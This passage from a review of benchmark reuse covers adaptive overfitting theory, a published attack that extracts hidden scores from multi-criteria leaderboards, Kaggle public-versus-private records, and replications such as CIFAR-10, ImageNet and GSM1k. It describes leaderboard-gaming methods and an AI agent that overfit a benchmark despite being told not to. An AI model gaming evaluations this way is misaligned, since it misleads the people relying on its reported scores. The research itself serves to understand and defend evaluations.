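B beats A by 10 points on the average. C's average is no higher than B's, so a Ladder that tracks only the average would reveal nothing about C. But C beats both earlier systems by at least 30 points on coding, so a leaderboard that lets users choose the weights has to report C's score too. Each of the three systems was the best so far under some weighting when it was submitted.

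Frontier capacity is the length of the longest possible sequence of systems in which each new one beats all the earlier ones by at least a fixed margin, under some weighting of the criteria that users may request. With one criterion and a margin of 10 points, the capacity is 11, because the error rate can fall from 100% to 0% in at most ten steps after the first system. With ten criteria that users can view only one at a time, the capacity is 101. If users can weight the criteria however they like, the capacity can grow exponentially with the number of criteria, even when the margin stays the same.

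Allouah and Duchi use this quantity to work out how many test questions an organiser needs to report the best score so far, under any weighting a user requests, to within a fixed error over k submissions. If the number of criteria is fixed, the required test size grows as log k. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k, the required test size grows as √k. Between these two cases, the number of extra questions needed because of adaptivity rises exponentially with the number of criteria until it reaches the √k level.

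If the number of submissions to a leaderboard rises from 400 to 40,000, the test has to become less than twice as long if its size follows log k, but ten times as long if it follows √k. An organiser would also need the √k rate to answer k arbitrary adaptive queries, so tracking only the best score no longer greatly reduces the test data needed. The theorem leaves the constants unspecified, so an organiser can't use it to work out whether five or ten criteria are too many for a particular test.

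The proof shows how a developer could extract a score in every round from a leaderboard that reports only the best score. The developer prepares a long sequence of systems like A, B and C, each of which will be the best under a known weighting. They then alter each system slightly, so that its score also depends on something they want to learn about the hidden questions. The alteration is small compared with the winning margin, so the system still wins, and the best score the organiser reports is that system's own. The developer then subtracts the part they already know.

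Releasing less feedback doesn't necessarily help. The √k requirement remains even if the organiser names only an approximate winner and gives no scores. The developer can submit two systems at a time, one with an unknown score and one with a score they have set themselves. The winner's name shows whether the unknown score is higher or lower, and a few repetitions narrow it down. Publishing full results for each task can't be safer than answering requests for particular weightings, because anyone can compute those answers from the task results.

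Allouah and Duchi simulated this with 36 criteria, 2,000 test examples and 4,096 submissions, nearly all of them random guesses. When the weighting changed from round to round, the error in the reported best scores was more than four times as large as with one fixed weighting.

### An attack on four language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi tested whether the problem arises outside artificial data by attacking saved results from four public benchmarks. HELM Capabilities and HELM Lite come from a Stanford project that tests many models under the same conditions. LiveBench regularly replaces its questions to limit contamination, and the Open LLM Leaderboard compares models whose weights anyone can download. The saved results record how each model did on each question, so the researchers didn't have to run any models.

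They divided each benchmark's questions into three parts. They used the first only to choose two strong models with different weaknesses, such as Grok 4 and o3 on HELM Capabilities. The second was the reused test, and the third was held out, so the attacker never received results from it. The attacker then submitted thousands of random "routers", each of which assigned every question to one of the two models, and combined the successful ones into a final router by majority vote.

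The researchers compared two kinds of feedback, using the same random routers in the same order. With scalar feedback, the attacker learned a router's average score only if it set a new record. With Pareto feedback, the attacker saw a router's scores on every task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all tasks and better on at least one. Both are more restrictive than an ordinary leaderboard, which would show a score for every submission. The attacker kept the record-setters under scalar feedback, and under Pareto feedback kept the visible routers whose average score was better than the midpoint between the two models' scores.

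Each attack used 32,768 submissions, except on LiveBench, where it used 2,048. The researchers repeated each attack 250 times, with different splits of the questions into reused and held-out sets. The gap in the table is the largest difference, at any point in the attack, between the best average score published on the reused test and the best true average on the held-out questions. The table gives the 90th percentile of this gap, so one trial in ten had a larger one. A false winner is a final router that ranked first against the real models on the reused test but not on the held-out questions.

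| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused questions | Gap in points, Pareto | Gap in points, scalar | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.36 | 3.86 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100% | 61.2% |
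| Average | | | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The final router did not rank first on the held-out questions in any trial. On HELM Capabilities, under Pareto feedback, its average rank among 68 real models was 1.3 on the reused test and 5.7 on the held-out questions. It was still a reasonable system because it mixed two strong ones, but its first place came from the choice of questions.

Pareto feedback helps the attacker because it reveals many more routers than scalar feedback does. On HELM Lite, an average of almost 13,000 random routers per trial had task scores that no earlier submission dominated. Almost none of them set a new record on the average score, so scalar feedback revealed no routers in nearly every trial. On the other three benchmarks, scalar feedback revealed only about two routers per trial, yet false winners were still common. These are mostly due to the winner's curse,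 because with so few routers to combine, the final router is little more than the luckiest of thousands of random attempts.

The attack accounts for only part of each gap. LiveBench compared scores on 204 reused questions with scores on 408 held-out ones. With right-or-wrong marking, sampling error would produce a gap of about seven points one time in ten, which is close to the entire gap measured with scalar feedback. The difference between the two kinds of feedback is more informative, because both were tested on the same questions. That difference was 2.5 to 3.3 points on three of the benchmarks and 8.5 on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

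Requiring a clear improvement reduced the number of false winners but did not remove the difference between Pareto feedback and feedback on the average score alone. On HELM Capabilities, the researchers released results only for routers that improved on all earlier submissions by more than half a point under some weighting. The false-winner rate was then 66.8% with Pareto feedback, compared with 8.4% when the same margin applied to the average score alone. Larger margins lowered the rate further but eventually made the published scores less accurate, because they also hid real improvements.

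This is a deliberate attack, which Allouah and Duchi present as a vulnerability, leaving open how often ordinary model development encounters it. Developers do use task-by-task results, the kind of feedback the theorem concerns, to decide what to change. But they usually make far fewer submissions than the attacker and have reasons for their changes beyond the scores. To find out whether the problem arises in practice, Allouah and Duchi suggest tracing which comparisons guided later models, then checking whether the gains persist on fresh questions.

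The results do weaken the idea that researchers protect a benchmark by responding only to clear improvements. Researchers who do this with one average score are running a Ladder, but if they respond to clear improvements on any mixture of ten tasks, they may be adapting to almost every submission. Reassuring evidence from tests with a single score, such as ImageNet, therefore may not carry over to benchmarks with many scores.

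### The Frontier Ladder

Allouah and Duchi also propose a remedy, the Frontier Ladder, which extends Shaky Ladder to several criteria. The organiser keeps a list of published results, with one score per criterion for each system on the list. For every new submission, the organiser does the following:

1. Find the weighting under which the new system improves most on everything in the list.
2. Add noise to the comparison, and check whether the improvement exceeds a margin.
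3. If it does, add noise to the system's scores, publish them and add them to the list.
4. If it does not, leave the list unchanged.

When a user asks for the best score under some weighting, the organiser computes it from the list. Step 1 therefore has to consider every weighting, including ones nobody has requested yet. Suppose the list contains a system that is perfect at maths and fails every coding question, and someone submits one with the opposite profile. The new system looks useless if the current user cares only about maths, but if the organiser discards it, a later user who cares only about coding will get an answer that is wrong by 100 points.

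Frontier capacity limits how many systems can ever join the list, and the required test size grows roughly with the square root of that limit. When the capacity is too large for this to help, the organiser can add noise to the best score under the requested weighting and publish the result, which needs a test size of order √k. Together, the two methods come close to the theoretical minimum for how test size grows with the number of submissions.

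These mechanisms may not be practical at realistic test sizes. For a target error of five points on only two criteria, Allouah and Duchi's general bound on the capacity allows about 640,000 additions to the list, far more than the 32,768 submissions in their attack. The true capacity may be much smaller, but nobody has worked out how it behaves at small margins. Allouah and Duchi ask whether simpler mechanisms could do the same job with less data. An organiser could also limit which weightings users may request. If users can view only one criterion at a time, the capacity grows in proportion to the number of criteria instead of exponentially. However, people who need some other mixture of tasks can no longer compare systems on it.

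## Competition records: public and final scores on Kaggle

The theory describes what a determined attacker could do to a test, while Kaggle's records show what happened when thousands of people tried to win competitions. Each competition has its own new test. Kaggle releases the test questions without answers, and entrants submit predictions for all of them. The server scores each submission separately on a public part of the test and a private part. Entrants see only the public scores until the deadline, when Kaggle reveals the private scores and uses them to decide the winners.

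The public part is therefore a reused test, while the private part is a fresh one. Kaggle normally divides the questions at random, so neither part should be harder. This avoids the problem Recht and colleagues had with their newly built image tests. Apart from sampling error, the public score minus the private score measures adaptive overfitting. However, entrants have the private questions, though not the answers. Adapting a model to those questions could raise its private score too, which would hide some overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues assumed that this was rare.

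### 120 competitions

Their 2019 study covered classification competitions that had at least 1,000 submissions before the deadline and a scoring rule used by at least ten competitions. Of the 120 that qualified, 34 used plain accuracy and 86 used other measures such as AUC, which reflects how well a system ranks positive cases above negative ones. Kaggle publishes only total scores, which are enough to calculate sampling error for accuracy but not for the other measures, so the study analyzed the accuracy competitions most closely.

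The researchers first plotted each submission's private accuracy against its public accuracy. If overfitting were widespread, public accuracy would keep rising while private accuracy stalled. In 33 of the 34 competitions, the fitted line stayed close to the line where the two accuracies are equal, so gains in public accuracy came with similar gains in private accuracy.

They then looked only at the top 10% of submissions by public accuracy, which are the most likely to be tuned to the public questions. The table shows the result for the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions.

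| Competition | Submissions | Public questions | Private questions | Public accuracy of the top 10%, compared with private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can we predict voting outcomes? | 35,247 | 249,344 | 249,343 | About equal |
| Allstate Purchase Prediction | 24,532 | 59,657 | 139,199 | About 1 point higher |
| TensorFlow Speech Recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 155,365 | About 1 point lower |
| Cdiscount's Image Classification | 5,859 | 530,455 | 1,237,727 | About equal |

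Roelofs and colleagues concluded that overfitting typically inflated the public accuracy of top entries by less than one percentage point. The speech result can't be overfitting, because those systems did better on the questions that gave no feedback. The Allstate gap probably does include some overfitting. Accuracy there was around 55%, so the standard error on the public questions was about 0.2 points. The winner's curse from picking the top 10% by public score could therefore explain only about 0.4 points of the gap.

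These gaps are far smaller than the worst case. The speech competition had almost eight submissions for every public question. With that many submissions, the boosting attack could raise the score from 50% to about 94% on a test of the same size with two possible answers per question. But the attacker would need to know every list of answers and its score. The entrants belonged to separate teams and knew only their own answers. They were also trying to recognise speech, and most of the changes they kept for raising the public score worked on the private questions too.

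The results for the other 86 competitions looked similar, with more scatter among the top entries. The researchers had no error bars, so they could not tell how much of that scatter was due to chance.

### Small p-values and trivial gaps

The third check tested whether the gaps were larger than chance would produce. For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues kept the total number of mistakes fixed and considered every way of randomly dividing the questions into a public and a private part. The p-value is the proportion of these divisions that would give a gap at least as large as the real one. If chance alone caused the gaps, about 5% of submissions would have a p-value below 0.05.

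Most of the curves for the four large competitions showed far more small p-values than that. The top 10% of submissions had the smallest p-values, and teams' first submissions had the largest. Adaptive overfitting would produce this order, since a team has no feedback before its first submission.

However, a p-value depends on the size of the test as well as the size of the gap. In the Allstate competition, the standard error of the difference between public and private accuracy is

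√(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/59,657 + 1/139,199)) ≈ 0.24 percentage points

A gap of one point is about four standard errors, which chance would produce in roughly one of every 25,000 random divisions of the test. The gap would still matter little to someone who wants to know whether the system is right 54% or 55% of the time. With only 500 questions in each part, it would be a third of a standard error, too small to distinguish from chance.

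The check also treats each submission as if it had its own random division, but all the submissions to a competition share one. If the public part happens to suit a popular type of model, thousands of similar submissions will all have the same small p-value and together provide little more evidence than one would. The p-values also ignore direction, so the speech competition's reversed gap counts as a departure from chance. A conference reviewer of the paper by Roelofs and colleagues suggested a more precise conclusion, that there is strong evidence that overfitting exists but that it is mild. That fits the data better than the paper's wording, "little to no signs".

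### The exceptions and effective test size

Roelofs and colleagues also averaged the gap over all submissions in each accuracy competition. Most averages were spread evenly between −2 and +2 points. Five competitions had larger gaps, and the test was flawed in all five.

The largest gap came from a competition on detecting surfaces with a robot. Its organisers confirmed that the split between public and private questions had not been properly random, so the gap could come from a difference between the two sets. Another competition had a public test of only 90 questions, and two more had private tests of 209 and 100. At 80% accuracy, the standard error on 90 questions is 4.2 points, so large gaps are unsurprising. A test this small is also easy to attack by changing one answer at a time, because each public question moves the score by 1.1 points.

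The fifth competition used about 4,000 recordings of brain activity, which sounds like plenty, but they came from only seven people. If a system tends to do well on all of one person's recordings and badly on all of another's, additional recordings from the same people add little information. Statisticians approximate the effective size of such a test as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of recordings, m is the number per person and ρ is the correlation between marks on two recordings of the same person. With about 571 recordings per person and a correlation of only 0.1, the 4,000 recordings are worth about 69 independent ones. Kaggle divided this test by person. If accuracy varied by 10 points from person to person, the averages for three people and for the other four would typically differ by about 7.6 points, however many recordings each person provided.

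Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 questions as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting, but note that a reliable recommendation needs broader study. The brain-recording case shows that the questions also have to be largely independent.

They set the five competitions aside as outliers, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions. Another of the paper's reviewers objected to this treatment of the brain recordings. Dividing the data by person is realistic, because a system in use will be applied to new people, and a random division would have made its accuracy look too high. The reviewer added that adaptive overfitting is a particular problem when two datasets have similar but not identical distributions. This is a fair objection. The study provides good evidence about random divisions of large tests, but very little about tests that contain only a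 few people, places or periods.

### Shake-ups

Kaggle entrants call a large reordering between the public and private leaderboards a shake-up. It can happen without overfitting. Suppose several hundred teams have true accuracies between 80% and 81%, and the public test has 4,000 questions. The standard error is about 0.6 points, so luck moves teams up and down by hundreds of places even though no score is far from the team's true accuracy. Roelofs and colleagues compared scores instead of ranks for this reason.

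Even a small amount of overfitting can decide who comes first. *Towards impactful challenges* (2023) describes a contestant who deliberately exploited the winner's curse by setting up a program to resubmit slightly altered versions of an entry five times a day, the platform's limit. One version led the final public leaderboard, but the contestant fell to seventh on the private one.

The largest shake-ups usually have other causes. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) examines 15 years of competitions and describes three with unusually large differences between public and private scores.

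In M5 Forecasting, entrants predicted daily sales of Walmart products. The public leaderboard covered one 28-day period and the private leaderboard a later one. Many teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05, which improved their public scores and seemed reasonable because sales had risen in June in previous years. Sales did not rise as expected in June 2016, and some of the public top 100 dropped far down the ranking, while teams that had avoided the multipliers rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places. These changes in rank reflected both distribution shift and adaptive overfitting, since teams had used the multipliers partly because they improved public scores. The test covered many products but only one month, so its effective sample size for questions about monthly trends was one.

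In the competition run by the trading firm Optiver, entrants predicted closing prices on the Nasdaq stock exchange. Public scores on a fixed test approached perfection. Private scores, based on real market data from after submissions had closed, improved only slightly during the competition. Here too, changed conditions and adaptation to the public test could both have contributed to the gap. In the third competition, entrants predicted a genetic feature of brain tumours from scans, with only about 310 samples. Scores were barely distinguishable from random guessing, so there was little real ability for the private test to confirm.

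Bönisch and Losaria also calculated an average for all competitions. Outside the extreme cases, a participant's private score differed from the public one by about 5–10% of the range of public scores. If public accuracies in a competition ran from 50% to 90%, that would be two to four percentage points of accuracy. The figure includes sampling error and distribution shift, and it counts differences in both directions, so it doesn't measure how much overfitting there was. A single very bad score also widens the range, which makes the percentage smaller.

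### Language models and AI agents

Roelofs and colleagues studied competitions held before large language models became common entrants. More recent records mostly cover single competitions, but they suggest that noise and unrepresentative tests are still major causes of differences between public and final results.

In a Kaggle challenge run by the chipmaker NVIDIA, more than 4,000 teams adapted the same language model to solve reasoning puzzles. NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard* mentions an entrant who was second on the public leaderboard and sixth on the private one. It also reports that scores could move by a few points when someone submitted again, because the model's answers varied from run to run, so a drop of four places is weak evidence of overfitting.

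NVIDIA's team had the opposite experience in a mathematics competition for AI systems. According to NVIDIA's *Math Test?*, the team saw no improvement on the public questions in the final days, then came first on the private test with 34 correct answers out of 50. The standard error of that result is about 6.6 percentage points, or more than three questions, so on a test this small chance can hide a real improvement as easily as it can create a false one.

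AI agents let developers try far more variants. In March 2026, an NVIDIA employee won a Kaggle competition with the help of three language models that ran 850 experiments. According to NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding*, the final system combined 150 of the resulting models. Each experiment was scored by cross-validation, in which a developer repeatedly trains on most of the labelled data and tests on the rest. Kaggle entrants can therefore run a large search without using the public leaderboard at every step. This may be one reason public scores have stayed close to private scores, although NVIDIA's account does not compare the two.

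A public leaderboard can badly mislead agents that do follow it. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) report results from their own competition platform. Agents built models from disguised market data, received scores on a practice year, then staked virtual money on their predictions in four private rounds of about a year each. Across 361 models, the correlation between practice scores and average private-round scores was −0.62, so models that scored higher in practice tended to score lower in the private rounds.

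Eight agents reacted to poor practice scores by reversing their predictions. They lost money on 24 of the 25 reversed stakes, while agents lost money on only 16 of the 714 other stakes. Five of the eight reversed their predictions even though their own held-out data showed that the original ones worked. At a live event in New York, all five agents that staked reversed predictions in the first round lost money, and the other six all made money.

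The main cause was distribution shift, because the practice year contradicted the pattern in the training data. In separate runs without the platform, 96% of valid models also did badly on the practice year, while 98% did well in all four later periods. But the unusual year led to a loss because the agents adapted to it. As with the M5 sales forecasts, the test had many rows but only one example of what mattered.

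Other comparisons are harder to interpret. *KompeteAI* (2025) tested several agents on MLE-bench, a benchmark built from past Kaggle competitions, and also submitted their predictions to Kaggle. All of the agents won medals at a lower rate on Kaggle, but MLE-bench and Kaggle use different test questions, which could explain the drop. Clark, in *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions*, found that agents often chose a final version that ranked below one of their earlier ones, though these agents had tuned on their own data and not on a leaderboard.

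### How far the result carries to AI developers

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, who all work or have worked at Kaggle, write in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) that they were "deeply surprised" by how little overfitting the 2019 study found. They argue that contamination is a more serious problem for language models, partly because every major model they had tested contained detailed information about the contents of standard Kaggle test sets. Roelofs and colleagues questioned whether limiting the reuse of tests makes results more reliable at all.

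The Kaggle data do not support that second claim well, because the competitions already limited what entrants could learn. Entrants saw their total score on the public questions, but not which answers were wrong. A company that tests its own model on a public benchmark can read every failure and run the test as often as it likes. The competitions are evidence that reuse does little harm under Kaggle's restrictions. The records don't show how much the restrictions helped, because they include no comparable competitions without them.

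Kaggle entrants and AI developers also have different incentives. An entrant who overfits to the public questions risks losing the prize when the private scores appear, so careful entrants distrust small gains in the public score and check them on other data. An AI developer usually announces the score from the reused test. If no private test follows, an inflated score does the developer no harm and may attract customers.

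Many AI benchmarks are also much smaller than the tests in the large Kaggle competitions. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 tasks, well below the suggested minimum of 10,000. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition based on abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and that they acknowledged the risk of overfitting. That is about 100 scores per task, whereas the largest of Kaggle's accuracy competitions had seven public questions for every submission.

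## Replications: old models on newly collected questions

Kaggle sets aside its private questions before a competition starts. Most AI benchmarks have no such reserve, so researchers who want a fresh test must build one years later by following the original procedure. They then run existing models on both versions and compare the scores and rankings. The developers can't have adjusted these models to the new questions, because they finished the models first. These studies also cover benchmarks that developers could download and run as often as they liked, which the Kaggle records leave out. The drawback is distribution shift, since nobody can follow the original procedure exactly.

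### New photographs for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In CIFAR-10, a model sorts tiny pictures into ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. Its makers chose the pictures from a collection of 80 million, filed under search keywords, and left many suitable ones unused. For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues used the same keywords to select about 2,000 new pictures from that collection. They matched each keyword's share in the original set because the classes have an odd makeup. The most common keyword for aeroplanes, for example, was "stealth bomber". One researcher took the role of the students who had picked the original pictures, and another checked the choices. The team removed near-copies of old pictures and ran no models until the set was complete.

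They then tested 30 models on the new questions. Accuracy fell from about 93% to 85% for widely used designs and from 97% to 93% for the best model. The models' ranking barely changed. Choosing new training settings recovered only about 0.6 percentage points.

A year later, Recht and colleagues added newer CIFAR-10 models and built a 10,000-picture replication of ImageNet. They collected photographs from Flickr, as the original team had, and paid crowd workers to check the labels. The best model on the old ImageNet test fell from 82.9% accuracy to 72.2% on the new one. It also dropped from first place to third, and the fourth-place model rose to first, but these models had been within half a point of each other on the old test.

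All these models learned from a fixed set of pictures instead of text and images scraped from the whole internet. Contamination is therefore unlikely, and the main question is whether the drops come from adaptive overfitting or from harder pictures.

### What the slope shows

The researchers plotted each model's new score against its old one and fitted a straight line. If newer models had adapted more and more to the old test, the slope should be below one. For example, suppose a newer model beats an older one by four points on the old test, and half of that gain comes from adaptive overfitting. It would lead by only two points on equally difficult new pictures, so the slope would be 0.5.

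The slope was 1.69 on CIFAR-10, with a 95% confidence interval well above one, and 1.11 on ImageNet, with an interval slightly above one. A one-point lead on the old CIFAR-10 test therefore grew to about 1.7 points on the new one.

However, a harder test can produce a slope above one without any change in how well the models generalise. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which every picture has a difficulty and every classifier has a skill. If the new pictures are harder by a fixed amount and equally varied, then

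new accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) − d)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x, and d is the increase in difficulty. A weaker classifier only just gets many pictures right, so it loses more when they become harder. Setting d to 0.45 for every classifier reproduces the published CIFAR-10 results closely.

| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Predicted from harder pictures alone |
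|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% | 92.6% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 90.1% |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 85.6% |
| Cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 73.0% |

The best model had the most chance to benefit from years of tuning, but its score fell no more than the formula predicts. This is better evidence against growing overfitting than the slope alone, because a harder test raises the slope, which could mask some overfitting.

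The ImageNet result is a little less clear. The accuracy of AlexNet, a model from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, which corresponds to a d of about 0.31. The same increase in difficulty would have left the best model at 73.7%, but it scored 72.2%. The 1.5-point gap could come from adaptive overfitting, or the new photographs could vary more in difficulty than the old ones, which would also lower the best models' scores most.

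Neither comparison rules out overfitting that affects every model equally. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that such overfitting would leave the slope and the rankings unchanged. They suggest that detecting it would probably require new pictures drawn at random from the original source, along with the old test.

### Why the ImageNet photographs were harder

Recht and colleagues blamed distribution shift partly because small choices in building the test had large effects. They asked at least ten crowd workers whether each photograph showed the object on its label, and called the share who said yes the selection frequency. They built three test sets from the same pool of photographs. In the set meant to match ImageNet, the average selection frequency was 73%, and accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test. In a second set, the average was 85% and accuracy was 3.2 points lower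 than on the original. The third set used the most frequently selected photographs in each category. Its average was 93%, and accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original.

This was puzzling because the original photographs had an average selection frequency of 71%, so the matched set should have been at least as easy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the gap to noise in these ratings. A photograph that 60% of all workers would select still has about a one-in-six chance of getting at least eight votes out of ten. The Flickr pool contained many mediocre photographs, so those with high ratings had often received them by chance, another case of the winner's curse. ImageNet's makers had already filtered out most unclear photographs, so a high rating there was more likely to be accurate.

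Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was now 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the replacements, so the replacements were harder to recognise. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that only 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. They also repeated the original matching with five ratings per photograph instead of ten. The drop grew from about 12 points to 14, as expected if noisy ratings were the cause.

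The remaining 3.6 points could come from adaptive overfitting or from another difference between the photographs. Engstrom and colleagues could not separate the two, because nobody can measure the models' accuracy on the original population. Their estimate suggests that any constant overfitting on ImageNet is probably no more than a few points. It could be larger only if the new photographs were also easier in a way the ratings missed.

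### GSM1k: new problems for language models

Contamination is a much bigger concern for language models, which train on large parts of the internet, where benchmark questions circulate. GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems commissioned to replace GSM8k's test questions. Human writers saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones that took a specified number of steps, without using a language model. Other people solved each problem independently, and the team discarded it if their answers disagreed.

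The researchers made several checks on whether the two sets matched:

- They gave people five problems, four old and one new, and asked them to find the new one. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.
- Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes each, so the new problems may be slightly easier.
- Two language models whose training data predate GSM8k, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, scored about the same on both sets. This check is not very sensitive, since both models are poor at arithmetic.

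The researchers then tested a wide range of models between April and July 2024. The largest drop on the new problems was about eight percentage points. Almost every version of Microsoft's Phi and most of Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k, whatever their size. Several little-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard also dropped substantially. Leading models, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, lost little or nothing.

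The GSM8k test has about 1,300 questions, so at 80% accuracy the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 1.6 points. Chance could therefore explain a drop of two points but is unlikely to explain a drop of eight. The consistent drops within the Phi and Mistral families are more convincing than any one model's result.

A model with a large gap may still have real ability. Phi-2 lost six points but solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size. And a small gap doesn't prove that a model never saw the old questions. If a model can solve 95% of new problems, memorising all the old answers would raise its score by only five points. Zhang and colleagues suspect something like this of Mistral's largest model, the only one in its family without a gap. The company seems unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone.

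### Contamination or adaptive overfitting?

GSM1k can't separate these two causes by itself, since both lower a model's score on new problems. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation by measuring the probability each model assigned to the exact wording of the old questions. Models that assigned a higher probability tended to have larger gaps between their scores on the old and new questions, with a rank correlation of 0.36. This suggests that contamination explains part of the gap.

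Some models were striking exceptions, however. The models that assigned the lowest and highest probabilities to the old wording were two versions of the same Mistral model, and their gaps were similar. Math-Shepherd, a model trained to reason about mathematics, had one of the largest gaps but assigned the old wording a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned it a high probability and had almost no gap, although their developers had found a few GSM8k problems in the training data.

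Zhang and colleagues suggest two other causes. Developers may have trained on data similar to the benchmark, or they may have saved several versions of a model during training and released the one with the best GSM8k score. Training on similar data should also raise GSM1k scores, unless the data closely resembled particular GSM8k questions. Choosing the best-scoring version is adaptive overfitting, but its effect is probably small. If a developer chose among 20 equally good versions with an accuracy of 80%, the winner's curse would add about 1.5 to 2.1 points on 1,300 questions, depending on how similar the versions' errors were. An eight-point gap would need another cause as well, such as contamination or many rounds of tuning.

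Dates can help separate the causes. If a coding benchmark records when each problem appeared, researchers can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after the end of its training data. Contamination should make scores fall at that date. Adaptive overfitting should make them fall later, when developers stopped using new problems to compare versions, because problems from between the two dates could have guided development without being in the training data. Newer problems may also be harder, but that would lower every model's score from the same date, whereas contamination should lower each model's score from the end of its own training data. In practice the dates are often unclear, because developers continue to train a model on newer material after the main training run.

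The gap can also be large when an AI agent does the tuning. Luu's *The benchmarkpocalypse* describes a more recent coding example, in which an agent spent a month building software to search text for patterns. The agent was told not to overfit, and it repeatedly measured its progress on a large public benchmark. On that benchmark, the resulting software was 1.4 times as fast as a leading Rust library. On searches from another benchmark, it was ten times slower, and some searches took too long to finish.

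The agent had the benchmark available throughout, so contamination isn't needed to explain the reversal. But the second benchmark contained different kinds of searches. It came from ripgrep, a search tool built on the same Rust library, so the library's developers had good reason to make those searches fast. Both adaptive overfitting and distribution shift contributed to the reversal, and Luu's comparison can't show how much each did.

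### Similar models make similar mistakes

The general bound allows up to 64 points of inflation for 400 submissions on 4,000 questions. The image replications suggest a few points at most, even after years of unrestricted reuse of the test sets. Feldman and colleagues proved that ImageNet's 1,000 categories make an attack harder, but that doesn't explain the result for CIFAR-10, which has only ten. Researchers have therefore looked for explanations in how people develop models.

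Mania and colleagues point to the similarity between models. The 66 ImageNet models they studied were all right on the same 27.8% of the images and all wrong on another 4.7%, so almost a third of the test had no influence on which model came first. Similarity also weakens the boosting attack, which depends on combining many independent guesses, because a majority vote among models that make the same mistakes repeats those mistakes.

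Mania and colleagues calculated how many models a test can measure at once if developers choose them all in advance. With 50,000 images and an accuracy of 75.6%, the ordinary union bound guarantees with 95% confidence that the measured accuracies of 257,397 models are all within one percentage point of their true values. Accounting for the measured similarity between models raises that number about fourfold. It rises to about 100 million under the stronger assumption that every model gets the easy images right and that mistakes on the rest are independent. They acknowledge that real ImageNet models don't fit this assumption exactly.

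These numbers make the benefit look larger than it is. The number of models appears only inside a logarithm, so covering four times as many is worth about as much as narrowing the error margin by 4%. Similarity could matter much more when developers adapt, because the huge list of systems they might have built would then contain many near-copies. Mania and colleagues prove that if a small enough group of models can represent the whole list, the error bound grows with the fourth root of the number of submissions instead of the square root, so the bound for 400 submissions is roughly what it would otherwise be for 20.

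Nobody has checked whether real development meets that condition. The evidence covers only models that people or search programs built, including some from a search that adapted to earlier results, not those they would have built if the scores had been different. Similarity is therefore well documented, but how much protection it gives is uncertain.

### Developers use only some of the feedback

The worst-case bounds hold even for a developer who remembers every score and combines them in the most damaging way. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, study more realistic developers. They model a developer's knowledge as a state that changes after each result and determines what the developer tries next. Depending on how they limit changes to this state, their bounds range from the mild one for systems fixed in advance to the severe one for unrestricted adaptation.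 One such limit reduces how much the developer can use results from the distant past.

Forgetting older scores helps limit the error. In a simplified case, each new system depends on only the last five scores. On a test of 4,000 questions, five scores can form at most 4,001⁵ histories, so each round has at most that many possible systems. Applying the union bound to 400 rounds then limits the error to about eight points instead of 64.

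But real developers do not forget so completely, because they usually start each round from the best version so far, which preserves the effects of many earlier choices. An AI agent can also keep a complete log of its experiments and consult it. Zrnic and Hardt show that their conditions cover some standard mathematical methods, including forms of gradient descent, which improves a model through many small steps. This supports the idea that adaptive methods can be fairly safe, but it doesn't measure how people respond to benchmark scores.

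Blum and Hardt's explanation was that researchers respond mainly to clear improvements, as in the Ladder. Recht and colleagues also mention this possibility, but their CIFAR-10 results include a counterexample. Cutout, a technique that hides part of each training picture, raised one Shake-Shake model's accuracy on the old test by only 0.12 points, or 12 pictures out of 10,000. This is too small to count as a clear improvement, yet its developers still published it. The SWE-bench Verified records described earlier also fit the explanation poorly, since more than half of the rises in 2025 were smaller than the leaders' estimated inflation.

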